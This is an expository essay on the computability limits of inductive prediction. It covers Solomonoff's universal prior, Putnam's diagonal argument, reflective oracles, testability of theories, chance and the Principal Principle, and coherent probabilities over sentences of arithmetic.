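If μᵢ generates the data, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions converge to those of μᵢ. This follows from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, and Solomonoff later proved a sharper version. The loss bound holds on every stream, so it also holds on average, which implies that the squared differences between the two predictions have an expected total of at most ½ ln(1/w(i)). For a weight of one in a thousand, this limit is about 3.5, so the predictions should differ by more than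 0.1 on fewer than 350 bits on average. If μᵢ puts all its probability on one stream, the probability that the mixture gives to each next bit of that stream approaches 1.

Solomonoff knew that no program can compute this mixture. If one could, the diagonal stream built against it would be computable, so the mixture would give that stream some weight w and never assign its opening bits a probability below w. But the construction halves or nearly halves this probability at every step, so it eventually falls below w. The difficulty is that no program can number the measures, just as none can list all computable streams.

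### A larger class with its own best member

The standard way around this kind of difficulty in computability theory is to admit partial programs, which may run forever on some inputs. The diagonal argument rules out a computable list of all total programs, but it fails once partial ones are included. We can list all the programs that turn numbers into numbers, and let fₙ be the function that the nth one computes. The program that computes fₙ(n) + 1 on input n has some number e on the list. If it halted on input e, fₑ(e) would equal fₑ(e) + 1, so it must run forever on that input, as a partial program may. A single universal program can therefore run every partial program, including itself.

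Levin did the same for probabilities. Suppose a machine reads fair coin tosses and writes bits that it can never erase, and ν(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. If the machine copies the tosses, ν is the fair-coin prior, and if it ignores them and prints the digits of π, ν gives that stream probability 1.

Some machines write only finitely many bits. Suppose a machine writes a 1 and then reads one coin toss. After heads it writes zeros forever, and after tails it runs forever without writing anything more. Then ν(1) is 1, ν(10) is 1/2 and ν(11) is 0. The last two values add up to 1/2 rather than 1 because the output ends after one bit with probability 1/2. An assignment like this, in which the values of a string's two one-bit extensions may add up to less than the value of the string itself, is called a semimeasure.

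These semimeasures are semicomputable. We can run the machine on all finite series of tosses in parallel and add 2⁻ᵏ to our estimate of ν(x) whenever a new series of k tosses makes the machine write x, so the estimate can only rise. Levin proved that every semicomputable semimeasure comes from such a machine.

A program can list all these machines, so there is a universal machine that reads the code of another machine and then imitates it. If the code is k bits long, the coin tosses produce it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The universal machine's semimeasure M therefore satisfies M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏν(x), where ν is the imitated machine's semimeasure. This means that M dominates every semicomputable semimeasure, and M is itself semicomputable. M is called the Solomonoff–Levin prior, or universal prior, and each universal machine has its own. It gives high probability to strings that the machine can print from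 a short input.

Suppose a 1,000-bit input makes the universal machine print the binary digits of π. M then gives every initial segment of that stream a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so its total log loss never exceeds 1,000 bits. The loss grows by at least one bit each time M gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. Because the total loss is finite, the probability M gives the actual next bit also tends to 1. The same argument works for every computable stream, so M meets Putnam's first condition in its stronger form. A program can also approximate M from below.

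### Why the predictions are harder to compute

A predictor needs the probability that the next bit after data x is 1, which is M(x1)/M(x). We can approximate M(x1) and M(x) from below, but the estimated ratio can rise or fall as the estimates improve. If the estimates are 0.02 and 0.04, the ratio is 1/2. If the estimate of M(x) rises to 0.08, the ratio falls to 1/4, and if the estimate of M(x1) then rises to 0.06, the ratio rises to 3/4. The estimated ratios converge to the true one, so the predictions are limit-computable.

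Sterkenburg uses the stream from Putnam's original proof to show that no other method can approximate M's predictions from below. If a method could, we could run it on longer and longer blocks of 1s in parallel until its estimate for another 1 exceeded 1/2. This must happen eventually, because M's probability for another 1 approaches 1 as the block grows. The estimates never overshoot, so M would give less than 1/2 to a 0 placed there. Repeating the search after each 0 would produce a computable stream of blocks of 1s separated by 0s, and M would give less than 1/2 to every 0 in it. This contradicts the fact that M's probability for the correct next bit approaches 1 on every computable stream, so M's predictions are not semicomputable.

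The shorter diagonal proof would not work here. At each step it must determine which bit is less probable, or nearly so, and rising estimates are not enough for that. Putnam's version only requires detecting that a probability has passed 1/2, which rising estimates can show.

If we count every limit-computable predictor as a possible method, M is included, but the short proof works again. With an oracle for the halting problem, a program can compute any limit-computable probability to any requested precision, and anything it computes with that oracle is limit-computable. The program can therefore build a diagonal stream against any limit-computable predictor, and another limit-computable predictor will have that stream built in. Applied to M, this gives a stream on which M falls behind another limit-computable predictor by an unbounded amount.

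The same problem recurs at every higher level of computability. If the machines behind the semimeasures can consult the halting oracle, the enlarged class again has a universal member, but by the block argument its predictions are not semicomputable even with that oracle. The next oracle lets us compute them, but then the short proof applies again. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that this obstacle remains for every oracle that gives definite answers. Sterkenburg concludes that no level of computability contains an optimal predictor for that level.

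### Four versions of the prior

M has two features that a Bayesian might want to remove. The probabilities it gives to 0 and 1 after a string can add up to less than 1, and it counts inputs that make the machine print only finitely many bits. Solomonoff removed the first by normalizing, which means rescaling the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. We can remove the second by subtracting the contribution of those inputs. Leike and Hutter determined how hard each version is to compute. In the table, a "double oracle" solves the halting problem for programs that consult a halting oracle.

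| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| M | semicomputable, not computable | limit-computable, not semicomputable |
| M, normalized | limit-computable, not semicomputable | limit-computable, not semicomputable |
| M without finite outputs | approximable from above with a halting oracle, not limit-computable | computable with a double oracle, not limit-computable |
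| M without finite outputs, normalized | computable with a double oracle, not limit-computable | computable with a double oracle, not limit-computable |

The negative results in the last two rows hold for certain universal machines that Leike and Hutter constructed to prove them. For each n, such a machine has one special input of n + 2 bits. On this input, it writes n + 1 ones and a zero. It then runs program n on each possible input in turn, writing another zero each time the program stops. The output is infinite exactly when program n stops on every input.

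The rest of the machine treats zeros and ones symmetrically. So once we remove the finite outputs, the string of n + 1 ones and a zero is more probable than its mirror image by 2 to the power −(n + 2) if program n stops on every input, and equally probable otherwise. If the prior were limit-computable, a program could guess whether any given program stops on every input and revise its guess until it settled on the correct answer, which is impossible.

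Removing the finite outputs therefore makes the prior less computable than M, though arguably more natural. Sterkenburg questions whether M is natural at all. Some writers interpret M's lost probability as the chance that the world ends, but if a stream of bits can represent any learning problem, it could represent the world ending too. And if we are willing to use an uncomputable prior, the plain mixture over computable measures is simpler. It loses no probability, and its only assumption is that the source of the data is computable.

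### Streams on which the universal prior fails

The convergence theorem allows exceptions with a total probability of 0. Sterkenburg reports that for any two Solomonoff–Levin priors, there are streams on which their predictions never converge, even though each prior dominates the other. This result draws on a 2007 paper by Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik, who found that for some universal priors the exceptions include random streams. A stream is random in this sense, which Per Martin-Löf defined in 1966, if it passes every randomness test of a certain semicomputable kind. With such a prior, the data can look like typical output of a computable measure while the prior's predictions fail to converge to that measure's.

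Dominance does not rule this out, even though it makes the expected total error finite. If a program could approximate the total error on each stream from below, the error would provide a randomness test that every random stream would pass. But M's predictions are only limit-computable, so this argument does not apply.

M also fails to learn a very simple pattern. Kusum describes a stream, built by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane in 2011, in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. The odd-numbered bits depend on M's own predictions and follow no computable rule. M never becomes confident of the even bits, because infinitely often the probability it gives the correct one falls short of 1 by at least a fixed margin. The normalized prior does learn the pattern, so the missing probability goes to the possibility that the stream ends, not to the wrong bit.

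Leike and Hutter used this stream to give another proof that M's predictions are not semicomputable. They compared M with a rival that copies M's predictions for the odd bits and gives probability 1 to each even bit repeating the one before. If M's predictions were semicomputable, the rival would be a semicomputable semimeasure, and M would dominate it. The two differ only on the even bits, where the rival has no loss, so M's total loss on those bits would be finite and its probability for the correct even bit would approach 1. It does not, so M's predictions are not semicomputable. M can fail to learn this simple partial pattern because the rival that predicts it is outside the class that M dominates.

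### Can a computable predictor approximate the ideal?

Solomonoff thought his prior could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". The usual approximations limit how long programs can be and how many steps they can run, and approach the prior as these limits grow. Researchers have also trained neural networks to imitate universal prediction.

In Sterkenburg's view, this standard gives almost no guidance. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine and choose limits so that the machine has time to run only that predictor. Every existing learning method therefore counts as an approximation of some universal prior. The theory gives no basis for preferring one universal machine over another, or for judging which approximations are better in the short run. Every computable approximation also fails on some computable stream, so it loses the one property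 that made the ideal attractive. He argues that little remains beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

Supporters would add that we should weight the hypotheses by simplicity. Sterkenburg replies that M predicts well because it dominates the other semimeasures, and that it would do so with any positive weights. We can also obtain exactly the same class of priors by replacing the fair coin with a biased one, and then shorter inputs need not be more probable. Moreover, every predictor favours strings that are short in some code, because we can choose a code that gives short names to the strings to which the predictor assigns high probability.

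*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows that two common defences of the universal prior conflict. The first addresses the complaint that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary. After ten zeros, for example, a prior based on a normal machine may predict another zero, while one based on a "gruesome" machine predicts ones from then on. Defenders reply that any two universal priors dominate each other, so each gives probability 1 to their eventual agreement. The second defence answers the complaint that the prior is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations.

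But two approximations may never come to agree. Each is a computable prior, so each gives probability 0 to its own diagonal stream, and one may give positive probability to a stream to which the other gives probability 0. If so, by a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, at least one of them gives positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same data.

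For example, if the data are all zeros, the probability that the zeros never end approaches 1 under a prior that mixes endless zeros with fair coin tosses, but stays at 0 under the fair-coin prior alone.

We could accept only approximations that rule out the same events, but then all of them would miss some of the same computable streams. Neth points out that this restriction would be a substantive assumption about the world, which Solomonoff wanted to avoid.

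The dilemma is a convincing reply to people who use both defences, but it does not show that more computation is useless. If each new approximation includes the earlier ones in its mixture, its total loss exceeds theirs by at most a constant. We can recognise this as progress by comparing computable priors with one another, without appealing to an uncomputable ideal.

### Oracles that answer at random

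A different escape comes from game theory. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so each wants to predict the other. The player who wins when they differ is in the same position as the builder of a diagonal stream. If both players are programs that try to predict by running each other, neither finishes.

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles to deal with this regress. The programs may toss coins and consult a shared oracle. A query consists of a program, some data and a fraction p. The oracle answers yes if the program's probability of printing a 1 on that data is greater than p, and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random. If the program sometimes hangs, the oracle divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in some consistent way.

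A program can query the oracle about itself. Suppose a program queries whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If its probability of printing 1 were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always print 0. If the probability were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always print 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2, which the oracle achieves by answering yes with probability 1/2.

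*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends 2016 work by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein. It fixes a reflective oracle and considers all the priors that programs with access to the oracle can produce. This class includes every computable measure and a prior that dominates the whole class. A program with the oracle can compute that prior's predictions to any precision.

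M's predictions were a problem because the denominator of the ratio kept rising. The new predictor's program uses the recursion theorem to obtain its own number. It can then query the oracle about the probability it has assigned to the data so far, and find that probability by binary search. It therefore gets the denominator to any precision without running itself.

The diagonal construction gives this predictor an opponent that queries the oracle about whether the predictor gives 1 a probability above 1/2, then prints the less probable bit. Because the opponent is a program with access to the oracle, the predictor gives every output at least c times the probability the opponent gives it, for some constant c > 0. The predictor gives each bit the opponent prints a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives each possible output of n bits at most 2⁻ⁿ. The opponent's own probability for that output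 is therefore at most 2⁻ⁿ/c. This makes its output almost as unpredictable as fair coin tosses, for which 1/2 is the right prediction. The predictor keeps giving both bits a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle's random answers then determine which bit the opponent prints.

Rounding doesn't help the opponent, because its approximations also come from the oracle and can vary between runs when there is nearly a tie.

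Unlike Solomonoff's class, this class also contains every prior that a program can compute from the predictor's own forecasts, as Kusum shows. One such prior is a rival that copies the forecasts for the odd bits and predicts that each even bit will repeat the odd bit before it. The predictor dominates this rival, so when a sequence follows this pattern, it becomes confident of the even bits, whatever determines the odd ones. It learns every computable rule for some of the bits in this way, and also rules that give only a probability for those bits. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the normalized universal prior can do the same, which Kusum's result does not settle.

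Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds on every stream. This form averages the forecast errors with weights that vary smoothly with the forecast, so a tiny change in a forecast cannot move a day from one group to another. It holds even if it snows on exactly the days when the forecast probability of snow is below 1/2. In that case, this predictor's forecasts must tend to 1/2, but each day's forecast still favours the wrong outcome or neither.

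The class leaves out many streams that a program can approximate. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and with such an oracle every prior in the class has limit-computable predictions. A program with an ordinary halting oracle can then compute the predictor's probabilities without any randomness and use them to build a limit-computable stream on which the predictor never becomes confident. The predictor is therefore optimal only among programs that share its oracle. It is also no easier to use than M, since there is no way to tell when an approximation is good enough.

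Wyeth and colleagues prove that limit-computable players can learn to play close to the best responses to one another in any computable game, even if they do not know its rules at the start. The result assumes that all the players share one oracle, which they admit is hard to justify. They suggest that the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

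For every stream, there is a reflective oracle whose predictor learns it. If a program always hangs, the oracle assigns all of its probability, so a suitable oracle can encode any stream in those assignments. The predictor with that oracle then learns the stream. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any noncomputable measure belongs to the class of every reflective oracle.

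## Truths beyond every approximable reasoner at once

A reflective oracle can encode any stream, but for most streams no program can approximate an oracle that does so. There are only countably many programs, so only countably many streams are limit-computable. No limit-computable predictor can learn a stream outside this set. This claim is much stronger than Putnam's, because when one computable predictor fails on its diagonal stream, another computable predictor always learns it.

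### Predicting a stream means approximating it

Suppose a limit-computable predictor is right about every bit of a stream S after some opening string x. Then S is itself limit-computable, because a program that contains x can approximate it. At each stage, the program has a current guess at the predictor's answer for any given data. It starts with x, appends its guess for x, and repeats this with each longer string.

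The guess at the first new bit eventually settles on the predictor's answer, which is correct. After that, the program guesses the second new bit from the correct preceding string, so that guess settles too, and the same holds for every later bit. We may not know which opening string x to use, since nothing indicates when the predictor has made its last mistake. But x is finite, so some program contains it.

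The proof also covers predictors that give probabilities, provided they eventually always give the correct bit a probability above 1/2. Good enough approximations to such a probability are also above 1/2, so guessing whichever bit currently looks more likely eventually settles on the correct one. The proof covers partial predictors too, because it uses their answers only on data from S. It does not matter if the guesses never settle on other data.

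Conversely, for every limit-computable stream, there is a limit-computable predictor that learns it, since the predictor can have the stream built in. The streams that no limit-computable predictor learns are therefore exactly those that are not limit-computable.

### A stream that no program can approximate

Let T be the stream whose nth bit is 1 if program n stops on every input, and 0 if it does not. Suppose some program made a sequence of guesses about each bit of T that eventually settled on the right value. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that can compute the guesses about bit e. On input k, it searches these guesses from the kth onwards and stops when it finds a 0. If the guesses settle on 1, e runs forever on every large enough input, so bit e is 0. If they settle on 0, e stops on every input, so bit e is 1. The guesses settle on the wrong value either way, so T is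 not limit-computable.

Every limit-computable predictor therefore fails infinitely often to favour the correct bit of T. This includes Solomonoff's universal prior, whose predictions are limit-computable. By contrast, on the stream whose nth bit records whether program n stops on input 0, every computable predictor fails in this way, but some limit-computable predictors do not.

The theorem does not determine how often predictors fail. If we put the bits of T at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and zeros everywhere else, the new stream is still not limit-computable, but a predictor that always answers 0 makes at most 20 mistakes in the first million bits. By contrast, if a fair coin produces the data, any given predictor is right about half the time, with probability 1. Since there are only countably many limit-computable predictors, the coin also produces, with probability 1, a stream on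 which none of them does better than chance.

### Giving a stream positive probability

A similar argument applies to belief. Suppose a limit-computable prior P gives a single stream S a probability c greater than 0. As opening strings of S get longer, their probabilities fall towards c, so we can choose an opening string x for which S has over two thirds of P(x). For example, if c is 0.1 and P(x) is 0.14, S has about 71% of P(x), and all the other streams that begin with x account for the remaining 29%.

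At every later step, adding the correct bit gives a string whose probability is more than two thirds of P(x), while adding the wrong bit gives one whose probability is less than a third of P(x). A program can approximate both probabilities and output the bit whose current estimate is higher. Its output eventually settles on the correct bit, so S is limit-computable by the same bit-by-bit reasoning as before.

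If P is computable, the program can estimate both shares to within a sixth and compute each bit, so S is computable. *Measures and their random reals* (Reimann and Slaman, 2008) proves this version and credits it to Levin (1970). *Randomness and Semi-measures* (2013) extends it to semicomputable semimeasures with finite outputs removed. Solomonoff's prior therefore gives positive weight to the computable streams and no others. This holds even for universal machines on which removing the finite outputs makes the prior no longer limit-computable.

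Every stream that is not limit-computable thus has probability 0 under every limit-computable prior. No finite amount of data can raise that probability, because conditionalizing on observed data x only divides it by P(x). Even if the data follow such a stream forever, a reasoner with a limit-computable prior remains certain at every stage that they will eventually depart from it.

### What the result leaves possible

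These theorems concern whole infinite streams. A reasoner can still believe any single true sentence by assuming it. It might even assume the sentence "the data stream is T", but it cannot draw all the consequences. A reasoner that gives this sentence a probability of one half should also give every opening string of T a probability of at least one half, and no limit-computable prior does so.

Reasoners can also learn uncomputable chances. Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability r, where the binary digits of r are the bits of T. By the law of large numbers, the forecasts of Laplace's rule converge to r with probability 1, so they become as good as those of someone who knew r. This happens even though the rule always gives probability 0 to the bias being exactly r, since its prior spreads probability evenly over all possible biases.

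A program could use the tosses to work out T. It would need at least roughly 4ⁿ tosses to determine the nth digit, about a trillion for the 20th, but with probability 1 its guesses would settle on the right answers. This is consistent with the proof about T because the information comes from the coin.

### Testing a theory without deriving its predictions

A computer could not test a theory that predicts T by deriving its predictions and comparing them with the data, which is how we test theories on a simple view of science. In *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, Kelly and Schulte (1995) asked whether a computer could test such theories in some other way. They required that, on every possible data stream, the test reject the theory at some point if it is false and never reject it if it is true.

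One of their examples is the theory that bit n is 0 whenever program n stops. No program can always tell which bits this theory constrains. But a tester can run all the programs while it collects data, and reject the theory if some program n stops and bit n is 1. It may do so long after bit n appeared.

That theory leaves some bits open. For a theory that predicts every observation, the answer depends on how many outcomes an observation can have. If the data are bits, a theory that a program can test in this way must have computable predictions. To find the nth bit, we run the test on all strings of length m, for larger and larger m, until all the strings it has not rejected have the same nth bit. This must happen eventually, because otherwise strings with the wrong nth bit would survive at every length. Since there are only finitely many strings of each length, the test would then fail to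 reject some infinite stream with the wrong nth bit.

This search fails if each observation can be any whole number. For that case, Kelly and Schulte found a testable theory whose predictions are far less computable than T. In a simplified version, the nth observation records whether the nth sentence of arithmetic is true. For a true sentence of the form "there is a k such that F(k)", it also records the smallest such k. No formula of arithmetic, however many quantifiers it has, defines this stream.

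A program can test the theory by checking the reports against each other. If a report gives 5 as the smallest k, then the data must list F(5) as true and F(0) to F(4) as false. If a report gives no such k, the data must never list any F(k) as true. A false report about one sentence either contradicts another report or requires a false report about a simpler sentence. After finitely many steps, this leads to a contradiction or to a false report about a sentence without quantifiers, which the program can check by calculation. The program eventually catches every false report, though it may have to wait for later data.

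Kelly and Schulte proved that no Bayesian whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic can match this program by giving the theory a probability that tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. A Bayesian must give the theory probability 0 as soon as the data contradict it, so the theory's probability stays positive only on opening strings of the predicted stream. The stream could then be defined from the Bayesian's probabilities, which would make it definable in arithmetic, and it is not. The program avoids this problem because it can take time to detect a contradiction.

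The Bayesian does succeed with probability 1 by its own prior, and Kelly and Schulte leave it to the reader to decide whether that is enough. That standard seems too lenient here, since a Bayesian can meet it by giving the theory probability 0 from the start. The program's success is also limited, because it cannot predict the next observation and can never confirm the theory. The theory is artificial, and Kelly and Schulte did not know whether any hypothesis of real scientific interest behaves the same way.

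### Theories of chance that no computable believer can follow

The philosopher David Lewis held that facts about chance are facts about patterns of events. On his Best System Account, the chances in a world are those given by the scientific summary of its whole history that best balances simplicity and informativeness. He also held that a rational person who supposes that a certain law gives the chances will assign each event the same probability as the law does. He called the general form of this rule the Principal Principle.

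Belot, in *That Does Not Compute*, treats worlds as data streams and asks which priors can obey the rule. A prior that obeys it must give positive probability to every chance law the theory allows. No prior can do this for a theory on which every long-run frequency from 0 to 1 is a separate law, because there are uncountably many frequencies and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many incompatible hypotheses.

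Belot argues that any plausible version of Lewis's account requires every computable stream to have a chance law and every stream to be random, in Martin-Löf's sense, relative to its own law. A computable stream is never random relative to a computable law that gives it probability 0, so its law must give it positive probability. A prior that defers to these laws must give every computable stream positive probability too. Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no computable prior does this, so no computable believer can defer to chance as Lewis requires. A variant of the argument shows that no computable prior can give positive weight to every coin with a computable bias.

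Approximable believers do better than computable ones in the simplest case, where each computable stream has the law that makes it certain and no other stream has a law. The normalized universal prior is limit-computable and gives every computable stream positive weight, so it defers to all these laws. But if T also has a law that makes it certain, no limit-computable believer can defer to the whole theory.

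Belot would not allow a law of this kind. He argues that we can use scientific standards to compare only finitely specifiable laws, and he identifies these with the computable ones. This identification is open to doubt, because "bit n is 1 exactly when program n stops on every input" is a finite specification of T. A Best System theorist who accepted this specification as a law would make the problem worse.

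He considers several ways out:

- Giving up countable additivity does not help, because the diagonal argument needs only the probabilities of finite strings.
- We could require deference only to laws that the prior gives positive probability. Belot objects that a prior could then satisfy the rule by ignoring all the laws, whereas Lewis expected reasonable people to learn the chances from evidence.
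- We could give laws only to a class of computable streams that a computable reasoner can learn. But any such class remains learnable after we add a few more streams, so the boundary looks arbitrary.
- We could require only that the prior's next-bit probabilities converge to the chances. The prior behind Laplace's rule does this for every coin, but no computable prior does it for every computable stream.

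The last option gives up the least, since it keeps the idea that evidence should lead a rational person to the chances. In *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, Barrett and Chen (2025) also connect belief to chance through randomness, deriving the Principal Principle from algorithmic randomness and exchangeable credences. Like Carnap's symmetric priors, exchangeable credences ignore the order of the data, so they suit coins better than deterministic patterns such as the alternating stream.

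Learners that try to name the probability measure generating their data again face the obstacle that no program can list the candidates. *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit* (2017) shows that a learner with a high oracle can overcome this obstacle and identify any computable measure from data that are random relative to that measure.

### Does nature contain such streams?

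If nature contains real chance, it almost certainly produces streams that no program can approximate, because endless tosses of a fair coin produce such a stream with probability 1. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* cites a related theorem by V'yugin that an efficient program that makes random choices can, with high probability, produce sequences that no computable forecasting system can predict. This kind of failure is not very troubling, because a reasoner that gives heads a probability of one half on each toss of a fair coin has the chances right even though it misses the exact sequence.

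This limit on reasoners would matter more if the laws of physics, or the chances they assign, were uncomputable. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 1994) reported little agreement on whether the laws of physics are computable, and offered new examples of uncomputable laws. It quotes the physicist Roger Penrose, who expected a future theory of "an essentially non-computational character". Schervish likewise saw no reason to think that nature shares the statistician's limits. Sterkenburg calls the opposite view, that we can only encounter computably generated data, "a stance that is hard to evaluate".

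No finite record can show whether a stream is computable, because every finite record is the beginning of some computable stream and also of some uncomputable one. Even with endless data and unlimited computing power, no method is guaranteed to settle on the right answer. An adversary can show zeros until the method answers "computable", then bits from a fixed uncomputable stream until it answers "uncomputable", then zeros again, and so on. Either the method changes its answer forever, or it stops and the adversary stops switching too, which leaves the final answer wrong.

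If every stream in nature is computable, then no stream in nature defeats all computable predictors. Putnam's theorem would still apply, since a physical machine could produce any such predictor's diagonal stream by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction.

The facts about T would also be the same if the universe were computable. The claim that program n stops on every input is a sentence of arithmetic, so a reasoner that assigns probabilities to such sentences must assign one to this claim, whatever the laws of physics are.

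## Probabilities for arithmetical sentences and the truths they disbelieve

People can be more or less confident that program n stops on every input, even though no observation of the world settles the matter. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, recall feeling tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture when Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed bound. The conjecture is the Π2 sentence that for every m there is a larger n such that n and n + 2 are both prime. Zhang's theorem does not imply it but seems to count in its favour.

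Suppose a reasoner gives a probability P(A) to every sentence A of arithmetic. The sentences can mention particular whole numbers, addition and multiplication, and their quantifiers range over all whole numbers.

### Coherence

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can list everything that follows from the axioms, and PA proves the result of every computation that finishes. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA cannot prove some true sentences. One is the sentence that PA is consistent, meaning that no proof from its axioms ends in 0 = 1. This is a Π1 sentence, because a program can check any given proof.

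A reasoner's probabilities are coherent if they obey two rules:

1. If PA proves A, then P(A) = 1.
2. If PA proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

It follows that the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1, and that B is at least as probable as A whenever PA proves that A implies B.

Many different probability assignments are coherent. We can extend PA to a complete theory by adding, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation, and there are many ways to do this without creating a contradiction. Haim Gaifman proved in 1964, as *Inductive Coherence* (2016) recounts, that coherent probabilities are exactly the weighted mixtures of these complete extensions. Some of the extensions contain falsehoods. For example, we can add "PA is inconsistent" to PA without contradiction, since PA cannot refute it. The structures that satisfy this extension have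 extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of these encodes the supposed proof of 0 = 1. A coherent reasoner can therefore be confident that a program will stop when it never does, as long as PA cannot prove that it never does.

### The Gaifman condition

Gaifman also introduced a condition that excludes the extra numbers. It requires the probability of "for all n, F(n)" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "F(0) and F(1) and ... and F(n)". Equivalently, the probability of "there is an n such that F(n)" must equal the limit of the probability of "F(0) or F(1) or ... or F(n)".

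The Gaifman condition matters for learning generalizations. Suppose a reasoner gives "all ravens are black" a probability of 0.1. After it sees n black ravens, this probability rises to 0.1 divided by the prior probability that the first n ravens are black. If the condition holds, the divisor falls to 0.1 as n grows, so the reasoner becomes certain in the limit. Without the condition, the divisor might fall only to 0.4, and the probability would never exceed 1/4, however many black ravens the reasoner saw. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) prove in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that priors can learn in the limit if they satisfy the Gaifman condition and do not give probability 0 to too many possible hypotheses.

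The condition is much more demanding for pure arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that the only coherent assignment that satisfies it gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false sentence probability 0.

The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers. If a program can check a sentence in finite time, PA proves or refutes it, so coherence gives it the right value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Now take a sentence of the form "there is an n such that F(n)", and suppose every F(k) already has the right value. If the sentence is true, some F(k) has probability 1, so the sentence, which follows from F(k), does too. If it is false, every F(k) has probability 0. Then "F(0) or ... or F(n)" has probability 0 for every n, and by the Gaifman condition so does the whole sentence. A "for all" sentence is the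 negation of a "there is" sentence, so its value is also right. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, so the induction covers them all.

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines this assignment. Suppose some formula picked out the code numbers of exactly the true sentences. We could then construct a sentence L equivalent to "the formula does not pick out L's code number", using a method much like the one behind Kleene's recursion theorem. L would be true exactly when the formula did not pick out its code number, which contradicts the assumption.

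If a formula defined P, then "P(A) = 1" would define truth, so no formula defines P. This is much stronger than saying that P is uncomputable. Formulas of arithmetic can define everything that a program could compute with a halting oracle, with an oracle for the halting problem of programs that have that oracle, and so on through any finite number of steps. So none of these oracles is enough to compute P.

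### Gaifman and Snir's compromise

Gaifman and Snir (1982) accepted this consequence in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*. They wanted a Bayesian account of learning from experience in a language rich enough for science, so they added empirical symbols to arithmetic, such as a predicate for "toss n lands heads". Their possible worlds differ in the empirical facts but share the ordinary whole numbers, so every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. Mercier and colleagues show that this choice already implies the Gaifman condition. If 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only numbers, the event that some number has property F is the union of the events F(0), F(1) and so on, and by countable additivity its probability is the limit of the probabilities of the finite unions.

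Gaifman and Snir noted that no such probability function is definable over the whole language. But its values on sentences without quantifiers, such as "toss 1 lands heads and toss 2 lands tails", determine all its other values. They therefore classified priors by how hard it is to define those values, and by this standard the fair-coin prior is computable. They found a trade-off between complexity and what they called dogmatism, or giving probability 0 to a hypothesis that might be true. For example, the fair-coin prior gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that the tosses follow a computable rule, while the uncomputable mixture of all computable measures gives it a positive probability.

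Mercier and colleagues object that sentences without quantifiers contain hardly any arithmetic, so this measure ignores the part of the language that was supposed to make it rich. The objection is sound if we want a prior that someone could use. A program can compute the fair-coin probability of any finite run of tosses, but it cannot compute the probability of "toss 1 lands heads and program n stops on every input" for every n, because this is 1/2 if program n stops on every input and 0 if it doesn't. Limiting the number of quantifiers would make truth definable, but a computable prior could then cover only sentences whose quantifiers have fixed upper bounds.

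### Coherence without the Gaifman condition

The result is slightly less negative if we drop the Gaifman condition and keep the two rules of coherence. Mercier and colleagues prove that some coherent probabilities are limit-computable but none are computable.

To build a limit-computable probability assignment, we go through all sentences in order and add each one to PA unless PA and the earlier choices refute it, in which case we add its negation. A program cannot always determine that no refutation exists, so it adds each sentence provisionally and switches to the negation if it finds a refutation. Its choice about the first sentence changes at most once. After that choice has settled, its choice about the second changes at most once more, and so on. Every choice therefore eventually settles. The final choices give a complete extension of PA, and we assign probability 1 to the sentences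 in it and 0 to the rest.

A reasoner with these probabilities can never change its mind, because conditionalization does not alter a probability of 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore mix several such assignments, each built on different assumptions about the empirical facts. Abram Demski had proposed another approximable prior in 2012, which draws sentences at random and keeps those consistent with the ones already kept. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior* describes a variant that instead draws programs, each of which may print an endless list of sentences.

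Mercier and colleagues, like Sterkenburg, do not think that limit-computability makes a prior usable. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve with more data, whereas a limit-computable prior comes with no such guarantee.

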